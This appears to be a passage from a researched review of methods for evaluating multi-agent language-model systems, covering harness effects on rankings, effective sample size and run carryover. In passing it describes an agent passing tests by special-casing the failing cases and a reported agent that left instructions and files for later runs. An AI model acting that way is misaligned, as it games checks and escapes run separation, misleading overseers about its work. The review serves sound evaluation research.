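When all models face the same tasks, no model can score higher just because its tasks were easier. The evaluator can compare two models task by task, which is more precise than comparing results from different tasks. Averaging over hundreds of tasks evens out lucky and unlucky results. Other researchers can later add a new model to the ranking by running it on the same tasks.

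Fixed tasks also limit the cost of evaluation. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that running one agent once on seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public collection of agent results, typically costs about $800 in fees. Testing the same agent in five harnesses would cost about $4,000.

Ndzomga asked whether evaluators could run fewer tasks and still rank agents correctly, using data from eight benchmarks and 33 harnesses. In one test, Ndzomga selected tasks using the results from all harnesses but one, then used those tasks to rank the agents that ran on the remaining harness. With the best selection method, 90% of pairs of agents were in the same order as on the full benchmark. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less accurate, with an *R*² of 0.65, compared with 0.90 when the harness was already in the data. A simple rule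 of keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The rule works on the basis that a task can't separate agents if all of them or none of them solve it. Some of the agreement with the full benchmark is automatic, because the selected tasks also count towards the full score.

A ranking can therefore be more stable than the scores it is based on, just as the equation of Kim and colleagues was more useful for choosing a team structure than for predicting its score. But Ndzomga ranked complete agents, not models, so the experiment doesn't show that the best model in one harness is also the best in another.

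### What a ranking implies about other conditions

To see when a model's rank carries over, write its score as a sum:

*Y*ₘ꜀ᵣ = μ + αₘ + β꜀ + γₘ꜀ + εₘ꜀ᵣ,

where *m* is the model, *c* the condition (for example, the framework) and *r* the run. The overall average is μ. The model effect αₘ is the difference between the model's average over all conditions and μ, and the condition effect β꜀ is the corresponding difference for the condition. The interaction γₘ꜀ is what this model gains or loses under this condition in particular, and ε is noise.

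If two models run under the same condition, the difference between their scores is

(α₁ − α₂) + (γ₁꜀ − γ₂꜀) + noise.

The condition effect has dropped out, so a framework that lowers every model's score by ten points leaves the order unchanged, but the interaction remains. Suppose the first model is five points better on average, and the interaction in one framework shifts the difference by eight points in favour of the second. The second model then leads by three points in that framework. A rank carries over reliably to other conditions only if the interactions are small compared with the gap between the models. Repeating the runs reduces the noise but not the interaction.

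The size of an interaction depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Doubling the odds of success raises one model from 50% to 67% and another from 80% to 89%, which is an interaction in percentage points but not in odds ratios. But if the models' ranking reverses between conditions, changing the scale can't remove the reversal.

### Three models in three frameworks

Emde and colleagues used their library, MASEval, to test three models in three frameworks on three multi-agent benchmarks, a total of 27 configurations. The models were Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are similar in price and speed. The benchmarks covered business tasks (MACS), resistance to attacks by another agent (ConVerse), and joint research and bargaining (MultiAgentBench). The researchers used two domains from each benchmark, kept the tools, topology and step limits the same, and left each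 framework's defaults unchanged.

The table shows MACS travel-task scores, which measure partial success in reaching the user's goals. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Framework | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | 84.0 | 59.8 | 90.4 | 78.1 |
| LangGraph | 85.8 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
| LlamaIndex | 74.7 | 71.0 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
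| Average | 81.5 | 63.9 | 72.7 | 72.7 |

Haiku ranks first in smolagents, second in LangGraph and last in LlamaIndex. Its average equals the overall average, so its model effect is about zero. Scores in smolagents are 5.4 points above average. Haiku's score there splits into

90.4 = 72.7 + 0.0 + 5.4 + 12.3,

where the last term is the interaction, together with any noise. In LlamaIndex, the same term is −8.9. Someone who saw only the smolagents results would credit Haiku with about 12 points that it gains only in that framework.

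Emde and colleagues conclude that the choice of framework matters about as much as the choice of model. On the travel tasks, the best and worst models within a framework differ by 23.6 points on average, and the best and worst frameworks for a given model differ by 17.7. Both figures include the interaction between model and framework. When each framework's scores are averaged across models, the best and worst frameworks differ by only 9.7 points. The corresponding difference between models is 17.6. Models account for 42% of the variation among the nine scores, measured in squared deviations, frameworks for 13%, and interaction and noise for 45%. So no framework is far better than the others overall, but the choice can matter a great deal for a particular model.

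Across all six domains, the mean gap is 14.2 points between models and 12.4 between frameworks. Gemini leads in every framework on mortgage tasks. GPT-5-mini leads in every framework in bargaining, where the ranking of all three models is also the same throughout. In the other four domains, the leading model changes with the framework.

The published table gives one score per combination and no confidence intervals, so readers can't calculate how much of the apparent interaction is noise. Emde and colleagues advise against reading the table as a definitive ranking of pairs. Noise also widens both gaps, because the best of three scores is usually somewhat too high and the worst somewhat too low.

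The logs suggest that at least one interaction between model and framework is real. In smolagents, which forces a tool call at every step, GPT-5-mini kept asking the simulated user for clarification. After reaching the limit of five questions, it misread the error message and repeated the call up to 23 times. It could still reach its goals, but it often used at least ten times as many tokens as the other models. It didn't do this in the other frameworks, and neither of the other models did it in smolagents.

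Large model effects are unlikely among models of similar price, and Emde and colleagues expect a bigger gap between, say, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 Pro. Gemini 3.0 Flash also served as the judge and simulated the environment throughout, which may have favoured the teams that ran on it.

### Larger comparisons of models and harnesses

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated the same kinds of effects from 29,923 task attempts on HAL. The data cover nine agent benchmarks, 54 models (counting different reasoning settings as different models) and 13 harnesses, but they do not test multi-agent teams specifically. The researchers used generalizability theory, a method for finding out how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. They calculate the reliability of a ranking of models as

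*R* = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₜ/*n*ₜ + σ²ₘₕ/*n*ₕ + σ²ₑ/(*n*ₜ*n*ₕ)),

where σ²ₘ is the variance of the model effects, σ²ₘₜ that of the interaction between models and tasks, σ²ₘₕ that of the interaction between models and harnesses, and σ²ₑ the remaining variance. The evaluator uses *n*ₜ tasks and *n*ₕ harnesses. A reliability of 1 means that the scores reflect only lasting differences between models.

Adding tasks doesn't shrink the term σ²ₘₕ/*n*ₕ. If the models differ as much in how well they suit each harness as in their average performance, testing on two harnesses limits reliability to 1/(1 + 1/2) = 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. Eight harnesses would raise the limit to 0.89.

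Using the same data, Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of models. An advantage that a model has in only one harness counts as a real difference when ranking systems but as error when ranking models. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

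They also estimated the agreement between two harnesses' model rankings at 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, a scientific programming benchmark, and 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, but the 95% interval for the second runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, too few to measure this agreement precisely. When the aim is a general ranking, spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks can help. The projected reliability rises from 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine.

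Public submissions to SWE-bench Verified also show large differences between harnesses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 submissions from 2023 to 2025 in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on which of nine harnesses it ran in. That range is 29.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 across the top thirty submissions. The researchers then compared pairs of harnesses across pairs of models. Six of the nine interactions between harness and model were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and in two cases the harness that did better with one model did worse with the other.

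A formula with no interaction between harness and model nevertheless fits a connected subset of the scores almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.989). This is weak evidence that interactions are small, because the formula needs 16 parameters for ten harnesses and seven models, and the subset contains only 20 scores. Harnesses also weren't assigned to models at random, so the teams' skill and effort may explain some of the differences. The names of the model and harness don't fully identify a system either, since three submissions that listed the same combination solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

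The ranking also separates the top systems more finely than the results support. The two leaders each solved 396 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 distinguish them. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between any two adjacent systems in the top thirty. On a larger version of the benchmark, with 2,294 tasks and systems of very different ability, 14 of 23 adjacent pairs differed significantly.

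Adding an agent can also change how models rank. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case from SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, in which adding a search subagent reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on otherwise identical infrastructure. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four harnesses and found that their ranking depended on the harness. However, the test had only 15 tasks, and no model's score changed by more than four tasks.

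### Rankings that depend on the other agents

When agents negotiate or work together, the other agents are among the test conditions. Suppose agent A wins 99% of its negotiations with B, B wins 99% with C, and C wins 99% with A. Each agent's average win rate across its opponents is 50%. Adding an exact copy of C raises B's average to about 66% and lowers A's to about 34%, although neither agent has changed.

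| Agent | Average wins in the original pool | Average wins with a second C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 34% |
| B | 50% | 66% |
| C (each copy) | 50% | 50% |

B now leads, although no agent has changed. Adding a copy of A instead would have put C in the lead. In the original pool, all model effects are zero, and the outcome of each negotiation depends entirely on which agents are paired.

The example follows *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), which also describes a real cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games, the second version beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first version in 60%. Elo ratings, which give each player a single number, predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

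Their solution, Nash averaging, works in four steps:

1. Convert each probability of winning to log-odds, so that an even match counts as zero.
2. Imagine two players who each choose a mix of agents. Each player's payoff is the expected log-odds that an agent from their mix beats one from the other player's.
3. Find a mix that no other mix can beat on average (a Nash equilibrium). If there are several, take the one that spreads the weight most evenly.
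4. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against that mix.

In the original pool, each agent gets a weight of one third. After C is copied, A and B keep their thirds and the two copies of C get one sixth each. All the ratings stay at zero, so copying an agent no longer produces a leader.

Balduzzi and colleagues apply the same idea to agents and tasks. They write each score as the agent's skill minus the task's difficulty, plus a remainder, which is again the interaction. When they reanalysed 20 players on 54 Atari games, the human player tied with the best programs. They suggest that programs had seemed better than humans because the collection contained too many games that suited the programs.

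The weights in Nash averaging depend on which agents are in the pool, and a small change in the results can shift all the weight to one agent. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may judge agents on only a few tasks even when data on many are available. Copies also matter in some applications. If half of the agents that a firm's negotiator will meet are copies of C, the firm should give C half the weight, and B really is the best choice.

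The original method handles contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Earlier extensions to more players and to games with shared gains did not guarantee that adding copies would leave the other ratings unchanged. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a general method with that guarantee, so an evaluator could also rate agents that partly cooperate. Its ratings are still specific to a given pool and don't describe how an agent behaves towards a partner outside it.

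### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, have directly tested agents with new partners. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built more than 80 test scenarios, each combining a game with a background population of other agents. In one game, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing unless someone cleans the river. The agents under test may train in the game but never meet the background agents before the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that because the agents already know the environment, the test isolates how well they deal with unfamiliar individuals.

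The main score is the average reward of the agents under test, without the background agents. There are three kinds of scenario:

- resident: the agents under test are the majority and meet a few strangers;
- visitor: they are the minority and may have to adapt to the strangers' conventions;
- universalization: every player uses the same policy, which tests what happens if everyone behaves that way.

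Leibo and colleagues illustrate the need for all three with the example of a self-driving car maker, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. They found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own. Results with familiar partners would have hidden this weakness. Leibo and colleagues also suggest measuring the background agents' rewards to show whether the agents under test do well at the others' expense.

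An evaluator could test the heat pump reviewer in a similar way, by pairing it with writers that run on other models or that other firms built. The original protocol would need changes, because it contains no scenarios about language and draws the tested agents independently from a population, which penalises specialists. For example, a draw from a population of writers and reviewers might produce two reviewers and no writer. For a team with fixed roles, the evaluator would have to keep the team intact and vary only the outside partners.

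In its security tests, MASEval always ran the outside partner, an attacker, on Gemini 3.0 Flash. This made the comparison between defenders fair but did not show how they would rank against another attacker. Xuan and colleagues recommend checking whether a conclusion still holds with other plausible partners and judges.

### The whole system or the agent in its environment

If an agent's behaviour depends on its partners, perhaps the unit of evaluation should include them. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue roughly this in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*. They propose the "agent-in-environment" as the unit and want evaluators to study how an agent reaches its result as well as whether it succeeds.

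They start with cases where different behaviour leads to the same score. For example, two agents fix a bug and both versions of the code pass all the tests, but one agent added special exceptions for the failing cases while the other repaired the cause. Let *M* be the score and φ a property of interest, such as whether the repair is robust. If two agents can have the same *M* but different φ, then *M* does not identify φ. A behavioural test adds a measure *B*, calculated from the logs, that differs whenever φ differs. For the bug, *B* might include the size of the change and how complicated it made the code.

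An agent may follow a different strategy in a different environment, so Cherep and colleagues recommend changing one feature of the environment at a time. In earlier work, they intercepted an online shop's pages and changed prices, ratings and other cues. The agents reacted to all of these far more strongly than human shoppers did.

Emde and colleagues take the whole system as the unit of evaluation and place the environment, the simulated user and the attacker outside it. Both groups reject the model alone as the unit, but they draw the boundary in different places.

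The whole system is the more useful unit for a firm choosing a team. The firm can change the roles and the framework but not how its clients behave, so it should test the same team with different clients. If each environment counted as a new unit, the evaluator could not apply the results from one client to the next without also explaining how far they generalise. The agent in its environment is a suitable unit for claims about how an agent responds to its surroundings, as in the online shop.

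Evaluators who choose the whole system as the unit also have to decide what evidence to collect. Emde and colleagues found GPT-5-mini's repeated calls in smolagents by reading the logs, the kind of evidence Cherep and colleagues ask for. The scores alone would not have revealed the calls. Cherep and colleagues still consider competitive benchmarks effective when the score identifies the property of interest. They explain how systems with equal scores can behave differently but don't measure how often this happens, so their paper can't show how often a ranking would mislead.

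### Which decisions a ranking can support

A ranking is most useful for choosing a finished system to use under conditions close to those of the test. The more the conditions of use differ from the test, the more the decision depends on evidence about interactions and behaviour.

| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Drop clearly weak systems from a long list | A public ranking of complete systems, if the gaps are large |
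| Choose a finished system for familiar work | A ranking on tasks like one's own, with the systems unchanged |
| Choose a model for an existing team | A ranking of models within that team |
| Decide which model is better in general | Results from several harnesses, including how much the order changes |
| Move a team to another framework or add an agent | A new comparison under the new conditions |
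| Let a team deal with outside agents | Results with varied partners, including the effects on those partners |
| Decide whether a reviewer is honest about what it checked | How often it makes false claims, under stated conditions and with logs |

Even when a ranking can support a choice, readers need to know the test conditions to judge whether their own are similar. A travel company that builds its agents in LlamaIndex, for example, might choose Haiku because it ranked first in smolagents. But in LlamaIndex, Haiku scored 59.5 on the MACS travel tasks, while Gemini scored 74.7. A mortgage lender would not have this problem, because Gemini scored highest on the mortgage tasks in all three frameworks.

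## What counts as one observation when agents influence each other

Repeating runs reduces the noise in a comparison, but only if the evaluator counts the observations correctly. A single run of a multi-agent system can produce many results. Suppose a research firm simulates the heat pump market with eight buyers, all copies of one model, who discuss their plans and then each name the highest price they would pay. The firm runs the simulation eight times and collects 64 prices. If one buyer argues early in a run that prices are about to fall, the other seven may all offer less. The firm then learns less from the 64 prices than it would from 64 buyers who had never met.

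The firm can repeat one buyer's answer only by repeating the whole discussion that led to it, so the run is its unit of replication.

### Effective sample size

Take *n* runs with *m* agents each. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's result and *r* the correlation between the results of two agents in the same run. The average over all agents then has variance

σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*] / (*nm*),

because each result varies together with those of the *m* − 1 other agents in its run. An average of *N* independent results has variance σ²/*N*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would be equally precise:

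*N*ₑ = *nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Eight runs of eight agents with *r* = 0.5 produce 64 results, which are equivalent to 64/4.5, or about 14, independent observations. If the agents are independent, the results count as 64 observations. If all agents in a run always give the same result, as the three reviewers did when they copied one judgment, the results count as eight observations, one per run. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 64 results to the equivalent of about 38.

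Adding agents to each run helps very little once results are correlated, because the effective sample size cannot exceed *n*/*r*, which is 16 in the example. Eighty agents in each of the eight runs would be equivalent to 15.8 independent results, while eighty runs of eight agents would be equivalent to 142.

Ignoring the correlation makes chance differences look real. With *r* = 0.5 and eight agents per run, the true standard error is 2.1 times what an evaluator would calculate by treating 64 agents as independent. If the evaluator compared two identical systems this way at the 5% level, they would get a significant difference about 36% of the time.

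### Correlation with and without conversation

Agents can give correlated results without communicating with each other. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated many reports that came from a single source of evidence. An analysis that treated the reports as independent became more overconfident as the number of reports grew.

Agents' answers to the same questions are also correlated because some questions are easier than others. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tried to separate this from the effect of conversation. They had 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer 724 difficult multiple-choice questions and then revise their answers twice. In the debate condition, the agents saw one another's answers. In two control conditions, the prompt had the same form, but the answers presented as other agents' were either the agent's own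 previous answer or answers to unrelated questions.

The correlation between two agents' correctness was already 0.96 before any exchange. The researchers then adjusted for difficulty, using the share of agents that had answered each question correctly in the first round. The remaining correlation was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after agents reread their own answers, and 0.04 after they read unrelated ones. By the formula above, 30 agents answering one question are equivalent to about 1.3, 2.8 and 14 independent agents, respectively. The adjustment is rough because it compares final answers with first-round difficulty, so if all agents independently improve on a question, the shared improvement also counts as correlation. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the remaining correlation was negative in both controls and about 0.5 after debate.

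The relevant correlation depends on the claim. To estimate a team's average accuracy, an evaluator needs many questions, since running 30 agents on a single question adds little information even if they never talk. To estimate how often a debate reaches the wrong answer to a particular question, the evaluator has to repeat the debate on that question. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies the same kind of correlation to repeated attempts at a task. A high value is desirable in that case because it means that most of the variation comes from differences between tasks and little from the agent behaving inconsistently on the same task.

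Some studies simulate many agents but run the simulation only once. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed 625 agents on a grid, where each agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its neighbours. For most conditions, the researchers ran one simulation and calculated the uncertainty across agents. This measures how much the agents differed within that run, but not how much the results might differ in a second run. If *r* were 0.05, the 625 agents would be worth about 19 independent ones. A single run can't show whether *r* is 0.05 or zero, because a positive *r* means that averages vary more from run to run than they would by chance alone.

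*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) calls reliance on single runs a critical limitation of earlier work and reports 30 runs of its own simulation of an online forum. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, also used 30 runs per condition and counted each run as one observation. They found that changing only the format of the agents' role description, for example from prose to a table, could change the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points. Thirty runs with a single format would have given a precise result but would not have revealed this dependence.

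### Thirty rounds of conversation between identical copies

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) is the most direct test of whether agents can still be counted as separate observations after they talk to each other. In each run, eight copies of Qwen3-122B with the same instructions and settings had to divide a budget among five purposes. The budget was a $10 million community grant in one scenario, Greenfield, and $5 million to help a company's workforce adapt to AI in the other, Riverton.

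In the main condition, the researchers gave four agents one private brief and the other four a different one. For example, one Greenfield brief emphasised education, and the other emphasised wellbeing and green spaces. The agents then talked for 30 rounds. In each round they formed four pairs, always within their own group of four, and each pair exchanged six messages. In the comparison condition, the agents received the same briefs but didn't talk.

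The main outcome was change in the agents' personality scores, not anything to do with budgets. Before and after, each agent filled in the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire that scores five traits from 1 to 5. The researchers added up the absolute changes in the five scores and called the sum drift. One Riverton agent's extraversion fell from 3.5 to 2.5 and its agreeableness from 4.0 to 3.5, while the other three scores stayed the same, so its drift was 1.5. The corresponding agent in a run without conversation gave identical answers both times, so its drift was zero. The researchers averaged drift over the eight agents to get one number per run.

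The table shows the averages over runs. Those in the last two rows are calculated from the published differences between conditions.

| Condition | Runs per scenario | Drift, Greenfield | Drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs and conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Briefs and writing alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefs only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Conversation without briefs | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
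| Neither | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

With the briefs held fixed, conversation raised drift by 0.917 in Greenfield (*p* = 0.0008) and 0.912 in Riverton (*p* = 0.0039). Drift is summed over five traits, so this is about 0.18 points per trait on the five-point scale. Drift also includes random variation in how an agent fills in the questionnaire, which is why agents that received only a brief drifted at all. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire with this randomness switched off, those agents gave the same answers both times, and the effect of conversation was slightly larger (1.227 and 1.094).

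Without briefs, the effect of conversation was less consistent. It was 1.225 in Greenfield (*p* = 0.018) but 0.383 in Riverton (*p* = 0.61), where the comparison was between five runs and three.

### Agents writing alone

During 30 rounds of conversation, an agent interacts with others, but it also writes a great deal about the budget and accumulates a long history. Zheng and colleagues therefore added the solo condition, in which each agent worked on the same problem for 30 rounds without a partner, using the same number of calls to the model. In each round, the agent reasoned privately, reconsidered its reasoning and stated its current view. The prompts included an instruction not to address or imagine another person.

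Writing alone raised drift by 0.688 in Greenfield and 0.713 in Riverton compared with briefs only, about three quarters of the effect of conversation. Conversation raised drift by a further 0.230 and 0.200, but these differences were not significant (*p* = 0.14 and 0.39). Their 95% intervals run from slightly below zero to about 0.5, so the partners may have contributed anything from none of the total effect to more than half of it. The researchers could match the writing and conversation runs only on the number of calls, because they hadn't recorded how much text the agents produced in the conversation runs.

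Comparing the conversation condition with the briefs-only control measures the total effect of a long interaction, including the writing and memory that come with it. A claim that agents influence one another requires the solo control. Without it, a reader might attribute the whole shift to social contact, although most of it also occurred in agents that had none.

### A shift in the average and a correlation within runs

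Zheng and colleagues conclude from the drift that "Each interacting population is therefore one replicate", but a change in the average doesn't imply that agents in the same run have become correlated. If conversation raised every agent's drift by exactly 0.9 in every run, the average would rise, but the agents' results would be as independent as before. Conversely, if each discussion pushed all its members' drift up or down together, with equal probability, the average might not change even though the members' results could be very highly correlated.

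An appendix to the paper gives the correlations within runs. The effective number in the last column comes from the formula above, with negative correlations set to zero.

| Scenario | Condition | Correlation within runs | Agents | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenfield | Briefs and conversation | −0.079 | 64 | 64.0 |
| Greenfield | Briefs only | 0.129 | 40 | 21.0 |
| Riverton | Briefs and conversation | 0.034 | 64 | 51.6 |
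| Riverton | Briefs only | 0.043 | 40 | 30.8 |

In both scenarios, the estimated correlation was lower when agents talked to each other than when they didn't. Zheng and colleagues warn that treating agents as independent could overstate the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91. That factor comes from the Greenfield agents that never talked to each other. They had no way to influence one another, so their correlation of 0.129 is probably due to chance. With five to eight runs per condition, estimates would typically be off by 0.07 to 0.09 if the true correlation were zero.

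These data therefore neither show nor rule out that conversation made the agents' drift dependent. Assuming roughly normal scores, the 95% interval for the correlation in the Riverton conversation runs extends up to about 0.36, at which the 64 agents would provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. The calculation also averages over all 28 pairs of agents in a run, but only 12 of those pairs were in the same group of four and could talk. A correlation of 0.1 between agents in the same group could therefore appear as 0.04.

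Other results from the experiment do suggest dependence. Every five rounds, the researchers asked the agents about their views and measured how many words their answers shared. In the runs without briefs, where all agents started out identical, answers overlapped more within groups than between them. This difference grew from 0.027 in round 5 to 0.109 in round 30 in Greenfield, and from 0.019 to 0.061 in Riverton. Among agents writing alone, it stayed flat or shrank. Agents that talk to each other come to describe the budget in similar words, even if their questionnaire drift shows no detectable correlation. An evaluator who finds no correlation within runs on one measure therefore can't assume there is none on another.

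Using the run as the unit is still the safer choice. It gives valid results however correlated the agents within a run are, provided that the runs are separate. It also wastes little if the correlation is zero, because the average of eight independent agents varies less from run to run than a single agent's result does. Zheng and colleagues got the same estimate of 0.917 whether they analysed agents or runs, but the *p*-value was below 0.0000001 for agents and 0.0008 for runs.

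### Exact tests with few runs

The *p*-values for runs come from exact permutation tests, which don't rely on a large sample. The test assumes that conversation makes no difference, which would make the labels "conversation" and "briefs only" arbitrary. All 1,287 ways of assigning eight "conversation" labels and five "briefs only" labels to the 13 run averages would then be equally likely. The *p*-value is the share of these assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

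In Greenfield, the lowest average among the conversation runs was 1.375, and the highest among the other runs was 1.1875. Of the 1,287 ways to assign the labels to the runs, only the real one gives a difference that large, so *p* = 1/1,287 = 0.0008. In Riverton, five assignments, including the real one, give a difference at least as large as the one observed, so *p* = 5/1,287 = 0.0039.

With three runs against three, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the label on every run reverses the difference without changing its size, so a two-sided test always counts at least two of the 20. The *p*-value therefore cannot be below 0.10, however large the effect is. The minimum is 0.029 for four runs against four and 0.008 for five against five.

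Zheng and colleagues replaced the agents' memory summaries with excerpts from the conversations. In Greenfield, the three conversation runs had average drifts of 2.00, 2.25 and 3.19, and the three runs with neither briefs nor conversation had 0.94, 0.69 and 0.69. The groups don't overlap, but *p* is 0.10, the lowest value the test can give with three runs per group. A test that treated the 48 agents as independent gave *p* = 0.00000006. An evaluator who plans to use a threshold of 0.05 should check before the first run that the design has enough runs to reach it.

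The same limit applied to five other models, which the researchers first tested with three runs per condition in each scenario. No model's results could be significant within a scenario, so they averaged each model's results across the two scenarios and counted each model once. All five averages were positive, which would happen by chance with probability 1/2⁵, or about 3%. The effects ranged from 0.09 for GPT-4.1-mini to 3.13 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

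Further tests, which compared eight runs with five, found significant effects in both scenarios for two of five models and only in Riverton for a third model. GPT-4.1-mini again showed almost no effect, and GLM-4.7-Flash answered the questionnaire so erratically that its results mean little. None of these additional models was tested in a solo condition, so it is unknown how much of their drift came from talking to other agents.

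### Effects that outlast a run or reach the next one

Counting each run as one observation assumes that runs are separate, but starting a new run doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the heat pump team orders a sales dataset just before it finishes. The evaluator checks the project folder immediately, finds no dataset and records a failure. The file arrives a minute later. If the next run uses the same folder, its writer begins with data that the first team ordered. The first score wrongly records the order as a failure, and the second run is no longer an independent attempt.

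Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, call these two requirements outcome finality and cross-unit separation. Outcome finality means that no later event can change the reported result. Cross-unit separation means that one run can't change another's outcome or relevant starting conditions. Either can hold without the other. Waiting for the file settles the first team's result but leaves the file in the folder, where it can still affect the second team. Giving each run its own folder protects the second team, even if nobody yet knows whether the first order went through.

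A replay of fixed tool calls, without a model, demonstrated both problems. In each of 200 trials, an agent's recorded calls triggered a service to save a value, which it did after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Scoring when the run ended gave 50 successes, all with zero delay. Scoring after the service had finished gave 200. Cancelling the pending operations and confirming the cancellation gave 50 again, but the other 150 were now real failures rather than unfinished work. The agent's actions were identical in all three cases.

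Casheekar and Tangirala replayed 200 pairs of runs to test whether one run could affect the next. When both runs used the same stored data, the first run changed the second run's result in 150 pairs, and the second run's success rate fell from 100% to 25%. This never happened when each run had its own storage, or when the software waited for the first run's operation to finish and then restored and checked the data. The wait has to come first because a delayed operation can undo a reset that happens too early. They built the delays and the shared storage into the test, so the results show how the problem works but not how common it is.

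Connections between runs also distort measures of consistency. τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, reports the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time should succeed in all three of three independent attempts 51% of the time (0.8³). If notes left by the first run make the next two succeed or fail with it, all three succeed 80% of the time. The average success rate is the same, but the agent looks much more consistent than it is.

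Such carryover has happened in real tests. Casheekar and Tangirala cite a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, about an agent that left instructions and files which later runs found and used. When an evaluator can't remove a connection, they have to either count the connected runs as one unit or model their dependence in the analysis. In the replay, grouping turned 400 runs into 200 pairs. The same choice applies to counting incidents, because many forbidden actions in one run, or in a chain of connected runs, are not separate failures. If an assistant is supposed to keep its memory between sessions, the whole sequence of sessions is the natural unit.

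Readers often can't check for these problems using public documentation. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the documentation for ten agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, τ-bench and WebArena. Eight clearly documented what they reset or deliberately kept between runs, but only three gave clear evidence for counting runs separately. Six didn't explain what happens to operations still in progress when a run ends, and two explained this only in part. The other two leave no operations in progress because their simulated tools finish each change before the agent continues. One person coded the documents, the benchmarks were not a random sample, and the private software may contain undocumented safeguards.

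Casheekar and Tangirala propose that evaluators keep an open-effects record alongside the run's log. A log may show that an agent ordered a dataset without showing whether the order went through. The record would list each operation or resource that might still matter after the run, with an identifier, its status when the run ended, the states it could still reach, and any way it could affect another run. The evaluator would use the identifier to check what happened or confirm a cancellation. An empty record is weak evidence that nothing remained, because the record includes only what the software or the agent reported.

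## What logs and incident records show

Evaluators also use logs to find out why a team failed. In the heat pump team, for example, the writer may have misread its sources or ignored the reviewer's comments. Most studies of logs sort failures into types and count them, and some try to identify the agent that caused a failure. Records of real incidents also show behaviour that nobody had planned to test.

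### Fourteen types of failure

Many studies start from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts failures into 14 types in three groups. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived it from 150 logs, which they analysed with the help of expert annotators. They also built a tool that uses a language model to assign the failure types, and published more than 1,600 labelled logs from seven frameworks.

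The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's κ of 0.88. This statistic measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance. If two annotators each mark a failure as present in 20% of logs, they will agree on 68% of logs by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²). To reach a κ of 0.88, they have to agree on about 96%. A high κ shows that people can apply the types consistently. It doesn't show that the types identify what made the runs fail.

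The table gives the published share of each type among all the failures found.

| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
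| Verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

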